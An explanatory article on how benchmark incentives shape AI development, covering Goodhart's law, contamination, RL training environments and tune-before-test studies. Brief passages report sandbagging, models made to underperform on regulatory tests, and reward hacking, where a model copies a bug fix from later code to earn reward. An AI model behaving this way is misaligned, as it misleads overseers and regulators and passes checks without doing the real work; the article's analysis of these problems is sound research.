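# How benchmark incentives shape the capabilities that benchmarks are meant to measure

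## What is a benchmark incentive?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. A benchmark incentive is any reward that depends on the resulting score or rank, such as research funding, sales, a prize or prestige. Such rewards are common because most people choosing between AI systems cannot examine them closely but can easily compare scores from a shared test. The rewards give developers a reason to raise the score, and they can get the same score by making a system better at the work the test represents or better only at the test.

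### Tasks, scoring rule and test conditions

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits released in 1998, is one of the simplest benchmarks. The task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, shown in a small picture. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the most common version, which has 60,000 pictures for training a system and 10,000 for testing it. The scoring rule is the share of test pictures that the system names correctly. The test conditions are the remaining rules, which cover what data developers may train on, how many attempts a system gets, and what tools it may use.

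For several years Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept a leaderboard for it on his personal website. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems, by benchmark score or (on some newer sites) by users' votes. In February 1999, the error rates on LeCun's leaderboard ranged from 12 percent of digits down to 0.7 percent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what scores can prove, puts the error rate of current methods at about 0.13 percent. MNIST has therefore reached saturation, which means scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between systems.

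### The score and the target skill

People want a machine that can read handwriting in general, not just the 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set. This broader ability is the target skill. The gap between it and performance on the test set can be hard to see. In the government data from which MNIST derives, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits, so a system had to cope with an unfamiliar kind of writer. MNIST removes this difficulty by mixing the two groups in both its training and test sets. The task and scoring rule are the same, but a high score on MNIST is weaker evidence of the target skill.

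In psychology, a construct is a trait or ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as general cognitive ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about the construct. A written exam on traffic rules may have high construct validity for knowledge of the rules but low construct validity for driving ability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka carry the idea over to AI in two steps. Running a model $f$ on a test set of $n$ items gives an average error,

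$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a test item, $y_i$ the right answer and $\ell$ the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the right one. This average is a good estimate of the model's error on new items of the same kind if three conditions hold. The test items must be independent of the model, so developers cannot have trained on them. They must be independent draws from a single population. And there must be enough of them. (The conditions are sufficient; weaker ones sometimes do.)

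All this supports claims only about more items like the ones in the test. Claiming that a model is good at reading handwriting, or at programming, requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, which means that measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, imply the inference $I$. On this view, validity is a property of the inference, so a benchmark can be good evidence for a modest claim but not for a more ambitious one. Another account treats validity as a property of the test itself, for instance a causal link from the construct to the score. The two accounts are compatible, but the first is more useful for thinking about incentives, because a reward can undermine an assumption in $A$ even if the test questions stay the same.

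### Who attaches rewards to scores

Journals and conferences reward high scores with publication. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom that a new algorithm is justified only if it beats the best earlier score. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas over marginal leaderboard gains, and objects that random variation between runs can exceed the improvements authors report. High scores also help researchers' careers when employers hire based on publications.

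Companies use benchmark scores to win customers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new AI tools. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get one high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. A company would be unlikely to spend that much on a score that nobody acted on. Journalists add publicity by reporting the rankings, and investors can also read the companies' announcements.

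Sometimes the reward is an explicit prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its subscribers' film ratings, and over nearly three years 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner, so merely adapting a system to the leaderboard would do little to help a team win.

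Governments also attach consequences to benchmark scores, and these do not always favour a high score. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks serve as evidence that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, which rewards high scores. They also help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, a label that brings extra duties, so a developer may prefer a lower score in that case. Eriksson and colleagues note research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, known as sandbagging.

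### A test that moved money: DARPA, 1987

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research funder, paid for much of early AI with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews and archives, quotes the motto of one of the agency's early directors of computing: "Fund people, not projects!" By the 1980s some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" of the researchers presenting it. DARPA then turned to narrow, well-specified tasks with clear measures of progress.

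Speech recognition was an early case. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. Systems built for any voice had to transcribe 100 recorded sentences from ten speakers, while those tuned to a known voice were given 100 sentences from four speakers. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right, with none added or dropped. The percentage correct was calculated over all the sentences, so a system could not raise it by skipping hard ones. Visiting speakers also read sentences aloud on site, where the systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

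Pallett banned the contractors from using the test sentences to tune their systems, but allowed so many exceptions for comparing grammars and algorithms that he conceded the material would have limited use afterwards. Both contractors also had the full pool of 2,200 sentences, written by BBN, from which all the test sentences came, and some of the grammars (rules that narrow down which words can follow which) were fitted to that pool. Pallett required each contractor to report results without a grammar as well, so that there was one score a tailored grammar could not raise. One of the first modern AI benchmarks therefore already had both a way to inflate scores and a partial remedy.

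Accounts conflict on how the testing affected funding. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits the DARPA manager Charles Wayne with restarting American speech and language funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and argues that no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time. Funders could see progress on a plot. In a passage that *Datasets* reproduces, Church adds that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the 1987 benchmark helped bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of funding, because the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The two accounts are compatible if money moved from one approach to another, which is roughly the shift from hand-written symbols to statistical learning that Koch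 and Peterson describe. Church is more persuasive on the dates, since funders had grown wary of AI before the test took place.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The standard warnings about rewarding a measure come from three social scientists, and writers on AI often treat them as a single warning. The British economist Charles Goodhart's warning was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks picked whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income, and tried to control inflation by steering it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property crash explained some of the breakdown, but it was worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's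 law* (2018) he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, made a stronger claim than Goodhart's. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the greater the danger that its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The danger to the processes themselves is Campbell's addition to Goodhart's point. One of Campbell's examples was police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves. Officers under pressure could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, which spoils only the statistic. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, possibly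 including some that he never committed. That damages justice itself, and correcting the statistic would not repair the damage. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, not just a statistical relationship. It is also more absolute, since Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell made the damage a matter of degree. The sentence leaves out Campbell's second effect, but the paper's abstract includes it, describing audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

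In AI, Goodhart's kind of failure would occur if a leaderboard's ranking no longer predicted which system works best. Campbell's second effect would occur if researchers neglected useful problems because solving them didn't raise any benchmark score. A more accurate leaderboard would fix the ranking but wouldn't lead researchers to work on the neglected problems.

### What developers can do about a score

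A developer who wants a higher score can improve the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. For a programming benchmark, this means making the model better at writing software, including software unlike the test problems.

The alternative within the rules is test-specific preparation, which raises the score on one test more than it raises the target skill. Much of it can take place in post-training, when developers take a model that has already learned from general text and make it better at chosen tasks. One form is training on the test task, in which developers use what they know of a benchmark's format or type of task but not its questions. This can leave all three of the statistical conditions above intact. A model drilled on one format will also do well on new questions in that format, so testing it on them would not reveal a problem. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own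 questions or answers in the training data, does break the independence condition. It can happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages on which someone has posted the test.

A developer falsifies a result by reporting a score that the system did not obtain or by letting the system copy from the answer key. People can disagree about where preparation ends and falsification begins. Campbell described teaching contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to their pupils' test gains and taught them the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test.

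Skill and preparation also overlap because of transfer, which is improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Practice for one coding test may make a model better at coding generally. Strathern's sentence is therefore too simple as a summary of benchmark incentives, since it concerns the quality of the measure and not whether the skill improved. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) place the problem at the point where "further optimization is ineffective or harmful", which allows that optimization may have helped until then. Hardt goes further in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writing that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but AI researchers put them on the internet and competed over them for years, and the field still advanced, most famously on the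 image benchmark ImageNet.

### A worked example

Suppose that a score is simply the sum of target skill and test-specific preparation, and that two models take the same test.

| | Target skill | Test-specific preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Model B | 55 | 15 | 70 |

Model B ranks first even though its skill is weaker. A customer sees only the last column and cannot work out the other two from it, because a score of 70 could also be 70 + 0. In practice, skill and preparation do not simply add together, but the customer still cannot separate them using the score alone.

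An audit test can help. It measures the same skill but carries no reward, so developers have no reason to prepare for it. If preparation for the original test doesn't help on the audit test, A scores 60 and B scores 55. Another method, tune-before-test, gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it, so that earlier preparation matters less. If that training raises both models' gain from preparation to 15 points, A scores 75 and B scores 70, so A ranks ahead of B under both methods.

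Suppose that both models were developed from an earlier model with a skill of 40 and no preparation. B's score has risen by 30 points, of which 15 are skill and 15 are score inflation. A's score has risen by 25 points, of which 20 are skill and 5 are score inflation. Score inflation is the part of a gain that does not reflect a gain in the target skill, and researchers on school testing have studied it for decades. The leaderboard would mislead a customer choosing between the two models, even though both are much better than the model they replaced.

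## How does a benchmark steer what AI developers build?

Benchmarks influence every stage of a developer's work on a model, from setting goals to announcing the release. Leaked test questions are the best-known way that benchmarks affect a model, but they can do so without leaks. Developers also use scores to choose data, practice tasks and which version to keep, and these choices shift the model's abilities towards the kind of work in the tests.

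### Choosing which tests to report

An AI developer can choose among hundreds of public benchmarks, and the ones it expects to report become goals for the staff who train its model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers named when they announced 139 model releases during 2025.

The most popular benchmarks mostly have answers that a computer can check. AIME 2025, a set of questions from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were close behind. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part, and three as testing coding. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety issues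 such as bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Developers usually put safety results in separate documents called model cards, which the study left out, so the data show what companies advertise, not everything they measure.

Companies also evaluate their own models on tests they wholly or partly created. This was true of 36 of the benchmarks, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. The practice can be reasonable, since a company that wants to build a medical assistant may find no decent test of medical advice. But the company then decides both what counts as success and what to train for. Baack and colleagues describe the practice as growing, because about half of the 36 tests date from 2025. That is weak evidence of a trend, since they have no announcements from earlier years to compare.

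### Choosing and buying training data

Developers cannot tell by reading whether a billion more words of textbooks would help a model more than a billion more words of letters, so they commonly train small models on different mixtures of text, score them on benchmarks, and use the highest-scoring mixture for the full-sized model. Suppose that extra textbooks raise a small model's score on a science test by four points, while extra letters raise no score because no benchmark covers letter writing. The developer will choose the textbooks, even if many customers want help with letters. The benchmark has then determined what the model learns from, even though no test question entered the training data.

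When suitable data do not exist, developers pay people to produce them. Mercor, a three-year-old company, supplies contractors who teach models to give better answers. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the AI industry, reported that Scale AI, an older supplier, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. These totals cover expert work of all kinds, and the share that comes from writing new problems in the style of a benchmark is unknown.

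### Practice environments for reinforcement learning

Developers also buy environments for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe an environment as the setting in which the model acts, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader, usually a program, that compares the result with a reference solution. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks.

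The model tries each task many times. One widely used method, GRPO, compares the attempts with each other. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average score over all attempts at the task, then the training signal for attempt $i$, leaving out a scaling factor, is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

Suppose a model attempts a task four times and passes once, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and the steps in the failed attempts less likely. If all four attempts fail, or all four pass, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

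Buyers therefore want tasks that the model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70 percent of the time. A benchmark needs a similar range of difficulty, because a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot rank them. One researcher thought the best task builders were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used." The same environment can be used for training or testing, though an employee of one startup estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one.

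Mathematics and coding came first because programs can grade them. Developers need every attempt scored quickly and consistently, and human judges are too slow and expensive for most of this. A program can check a numerical answer or run tests on code. Many mathematics problems also don't need an environment, since the model has no tools to use. Barber and Denain's interviewees now see rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which one founder attributed to the labs' preference for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Developers can have another language model grade less clear-cut work against a list of criteria.

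Even when a task can be graded, training does not reward qualities that the grader does not measure. Two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one is much easier for other engineers to maintain. A model can also earn a high score without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may copy the fix from a later version of the code. If the developer does not notice, training makes the trick more common. Interviewees said that preventing reward hacking is the most important quality of a good environment, and one founder said that achieving this takes many rounds of checking.

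### What the environments cost

Barber and Denain collected the following prices from their interviewees and from published estimates.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
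| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

Labs pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment. Total spending is harder to establish. The most quoted figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing VC invests in the industry and has no obvious reason to understate the market, so the $1 billion is best read as a plan. Labs also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret, and suppliers' revenue doesn't include that work.

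Investors expect the market for environments to grow. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Wing VC, another fund and insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta backed a startup whose environments both train and test AI agents. Environments are still cheap compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

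Benchmarks shape some of the training environments that AI labs buy. Many coding environments copy the format of SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, and the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks. Labs likely have another reason to buy office tasks, since businesses will pay for a model that can do them. A lab could buy the same environment to serve customers or to raise a benchmark score, so its purchases alone do not reveal its motive.

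### Choosing a version and announcing it

Training produces many versions of a model, and benchmark scores help the developer choose one to release. Choosing the top scorer can raise the reported score even when no version is better than the rest. Suppose ten versions have equal skill and their scores vary only by chance, independently and on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above the group's mean. If the versions do differ in skill, choosing the top scorer also tends to select a better model. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tried many private versions of it on the voting site Chatbot Arena.

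Companies choose which benchmark scores the public sees when they announce a model. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2 percent of the benchmarks in their data appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent in the announcement of only one model. They conclude that customers can make few comparisons between companies. These percentages somewhat overstate the problem because an obscure test counts as much as AIME 2025, but even AIME 2025 was missing from more than half of the announcements.

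Companies also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was built to test coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies can thus use the same score to support a claim about whichever skill they want to advertise.

Companies kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 percent of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of the test's appearances in announcements came after that report. This suggests that a company gains more from a famous test than it loses from the test's flaws. The timing doesn't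 show that companies ignored the criticism, since the test was new and its use was spreading anyway.

### The cycle of harder tests

Test makers look for tasks that current models fail. Once a test attracts attention, developers collect data and build environments for that kind of task. Scores rise until the test saturates, and somebody designs a harder one. In a podcast by Epoch AI, which makes benchmarks, the host said most tests now last only months and very good ones a year or two, and that new ones can cost millions of dollars. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, cited GPQA as a success because it lasted about two years. Baack and colleagues' data fit this turnover. Of the benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025, 71.9 percent were no more than about three years old, and 28.1 percent had come out that year.

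Some tests saturate even though no developer targeted them. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch helped design MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. Developers could not have trained for MirrorCode before it was public, though they may have trained on similar work.

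That possibility also weakens secret tests. Burnham pointed out that a lab might happen to buy an environment that closely resembles a hidden benchmark, because test makers and environment builders have similar ideas. The score would then partly reflect training on the test task, even though nobody had leaked a question.

Each new test is harder, but test makers still favour what a computer can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems that mathematicians chose for their inherent interest. Epoch accepts a problem only if a program can verify the solution, which excludes many questions whose answer would be a long written proof. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks choosing the task is now harder than "hill-climbing", or raising a score step by step (*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, 2026).

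### Who pays for benchmarks

As benchmarks become more expensive, their makers depend more on the companies whose models they test. In Baack and colleagues' data, 43.9 percent of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0 percent in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3 percent in industry and 33.0 percent in universities.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is the best-known case of a developer paying for a test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set reserved for checking. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results. Epoch admitted that it had not explained the relationship clearly enough, which had raised concerns among contributors and the public.

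The arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage even if it never trained on the problems. It could study their style and difficulty, or use them to compare versions of a model, while its competitors could not. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used the data at all to guide how it developed o1 and o3. Outsiders cannot confirm that, but they can compare a model's results on the holdout set with its results on the rest, and a large gap would be suspicious. A small gap would be stronger evidence against memorised answers than against practice on the same style of problem.

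OpenAI's money also produced a test that other people could use. Funding from a developer does not by itself make the questions good or bad. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The collection now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

Sponsors can also pay for progress on a test by offering prizes. Because a sponsor pays only for results, it can attract far more work than the prize money would buy, as Netflix did. What the sponsor gets depends on the rules. Netflix's secret ratings discouraged teams from tailoring their systems to the leaderboard, whereas a bounty like Prime Intellect's turns a public benchmark into training material that any lab can use.

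### How far researchers follow leaderboards

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, whom they recruited through the University of Waterloo and by referral. Seven chose AI models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand.

The pressure was strongest among the three who worked on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. All three said that reviewers expected comparisons with the top-scoring models. The researchers in human-computer interaction, computer systems and privacy reported no such demand. Reviewers asked one participant why a paper did not use a larger model, which the participant's university could not afford to run. Benchmark incentives can therefore affect researchers who never try to top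 a leaderboard, through the reviewers who decide what gets published.

Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them to roughly narrow down the options. Their own figures don't fully support this. They recorded that attitude for only six participants, and the five who barely knew of leaderboards are unlikely to have relied on them much. The study included one to three people from each field, so it can show that the pressure exists but not how common it is. None of the participants train models at the large companies, where the pressure probably has the greatest effect on what gets built.

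### Ideas that score badly at first

Reviewers and employers who favour high benchmark scores may drop ideas that would have become valuable later. *Position*, by Sobhan Lotfi, Lachin Naghashyar, Joel Lehman, Peter Norvig and others, makes this argument using exaptation, the biological term for the reuse of a trait for a function other than the one it evolved for. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors later became part of the middle ear. A trait has to survive until the new use arises, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that research ideas do too. Ideas whose value can't yet be measured are less likely to survive when they are selected by benchmark.

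Benchmarks can steer researchers away from methods that later prove important, as happened with neural networks. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers switched to them. Neural networks needed more data and faster processors, and once these arrived, they became the basis of modern AI. The long short-term memory network, a 1997 design for handling sequences such as speech, attracted little notice for years but later powered voice assistants. A new idea also starts at a disadvantage because its inventors must both explain it and match the scores of an established method that the field has spent years tuning.

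A third example is less convincing because peer review worked in that case. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other, did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

A weakness in this argument is that all these ideas eventually succeeded. They show that benchmarks can delay an idea, but nobody can point to a valuable idea that disappeared completely. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite research showing that the range of topics in AI has stopped widening, though they accept that computing costs and the rise of industrial research contributed.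 The low benchmark scores of neural networks in the 1990s were accurate, since the networks did perform worse on the hardware and data available. Results on another benchmark, ImageNet, persuaded the field to return to them in 2012.

One argument for shared tests is that they help researchers coordinate. *Position* itself credits the statistician David Donoho with the best version of this argument, which is that when researchers share data and code and compete on the same task, anyone can easily check a result and build on it. Sadeghi and colleagues describe leaderboards as "coordination devices", useful as common reference points even to people who doubt the rankings. Without common tests, researchers would have to rely on reputation or on each company's own account of its models.

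Shared tests also help keep companies honest about their private evaluations. A company can run tests privately and publish only the flattering results. If outsiders can repeat a test, they can publish a different number, and a company that expects this has a reason to report accurately. Epoch's right to test any model on FrontierMath serves this purpose, even though OpenAI paid for the problems. This check works only for skills the test covers, so it does little for the unmeasured ideas that worry Lotfi and colleagues.

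One proposed remedy keeps the benchmarks but has conferences judge papers under two separate schemes, one that rewards high scores and one that rewards novelty, and accept the best papers from each. Researchers could then publish a promising method that scores poorly, and they would still have a shared test to show when it improves.

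## How much of a score gain comes from preparing for the test?

Researchers can estimate the effect of preparation by giving every model the same preparation or by testing models on new questions of the same kind. On two leading benchmarks of 2022 to 2024, equal preparation removed almost all of newer models' lead over older models that had used the same amount of computing. When 16 models were tested on new questions, their average score fell by 14 points on a famous mathematics competition but did not fall on an easier test. The share of a gain due to preparation therefore varies widely between benchmarks, and each method misses some kinds of preparation.

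### Practising the task and leaking the questions

Suppose a benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. A developer adds thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data, and the model gets better at comparing listed options and replying with a letter. This is called training on the test task. The developers of StableLM 2, a 2024 model, rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Developers can also train on the test task unintentionally, when they choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

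*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a clear example of contamination in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers gave the model a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and the test's misspelling "examble", although none of this was in the prompt.

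The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and its reference answer exactly. ERNIE did this for 96.3 percent of HumanEval and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A competitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, did it for 9.1 and 0.8 percent. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

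This correction is harsh because it cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 percent to 3.7 percent, although the model could probably solve many of those problems without having seen them. The inflation from the detected leaks is therefore between zero and 16.6 points. Any leaks that the model did not recite word for word would add to the inflation.

### Fifty-six models at equal computing power

Training on the test task is hard to detect because the training data need not contain any test questions, and few developers publish that data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, got around this with tune-before-test, which trains every model on the same task data before scoring it.

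They compared 56 base models, which have learned from general text but have had no post-training. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention practices like StableLM's around then. Moving the date by two months in either direction made little difference.

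Newer models often use more computing power, which raises scores by itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.
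- $C$ is its training compute, and $\log C$ is the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in compute counts as an equal step.
- $c_e$ is the point on the logarithmic scale where models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the $\max$ term is zero.
- $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises with $\log C$ beyond that point.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 with four options.
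- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- $\epsilon$ is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

Newer models scored an estimated 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU ($\theta = 0.073$) and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K ($\theta = 0.191$) than older models with the same compute.

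Each model was then trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. After this equal preparation, the gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the training, and some that had scored near chance improved by ten points or more. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

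The adjustment also changed how the models compared. On average a model moved 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, two older model families. Afterwards the three had similar scores for their compute.

### Recreating the gap

The gap could have disappeared for other reasons, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate it. They trained some older models on one round of the practice data. These models outscored the other older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. Further training for both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. A classifier given only a model's compute and score could partly tell older models from newer ones, but did little better than chance once the older ones had been trained on the practice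 data.

Their other check changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC Challenge, which asks grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Both usually use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. In this format, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, listing all the options and asking for a letter, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other tests then removed most of both leads.

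Putting MMLU's questions in cloze format also shrank the gap between newer and older models, from about 7 points to less than one.

The newer models seem to have gained more from practice with the multiple-choice format than from memorised answers. A model that had memorised the answer to a science question should have an advantage in either format, but the newer models led only on multiple choice. Memorisation could still explain this if the leaked questions came with lettered options and the models had learned only the letters. That is less likely, because older models caught up after training on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily "know more".

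### Could equal practice hide real differences?

Models that score equally after tune-before-test may still have differed in ability beforehand, because the training could have taught the weaker ones something the stronger ones already knew. The method relies on training each model until more training would make no difference, so that what the model did earlier no longer matters. The older models caught up, which suggests that they reached this point but does not prove it.

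After fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples), models trained with more compute still scored higher, and the equation explained 99 percent of the variation in scores on MMLU and 96 percent on GSM8K. Both benchmarks could still separate strong models from weak ones, which answers the simplest version of the objection, that fine-tuning makes all models look alike.

The objection has more force for GSM8K, because 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics, whereas learning to answer with a letter adds nothing to its knowledge. If the newer models had gained real arithmetic skill from better data, these problems could have taught the older models the same skill and closed the gap. There was also no change of format to test the idea, although there was one for MMLU. The experiment is good evidence that practice produced the 19-point lead, but it doesn't show how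 much of that lead was score inflation and how much was skill.

The estimates are also less precise than "half a point" suggests. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from practice. For GSM8K the estimate was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real lead of about six points is still compatible with the data. For MMLU the standard error was only 0.9 points.

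Five harder benchmarks gave less tidy results:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before equal practice (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
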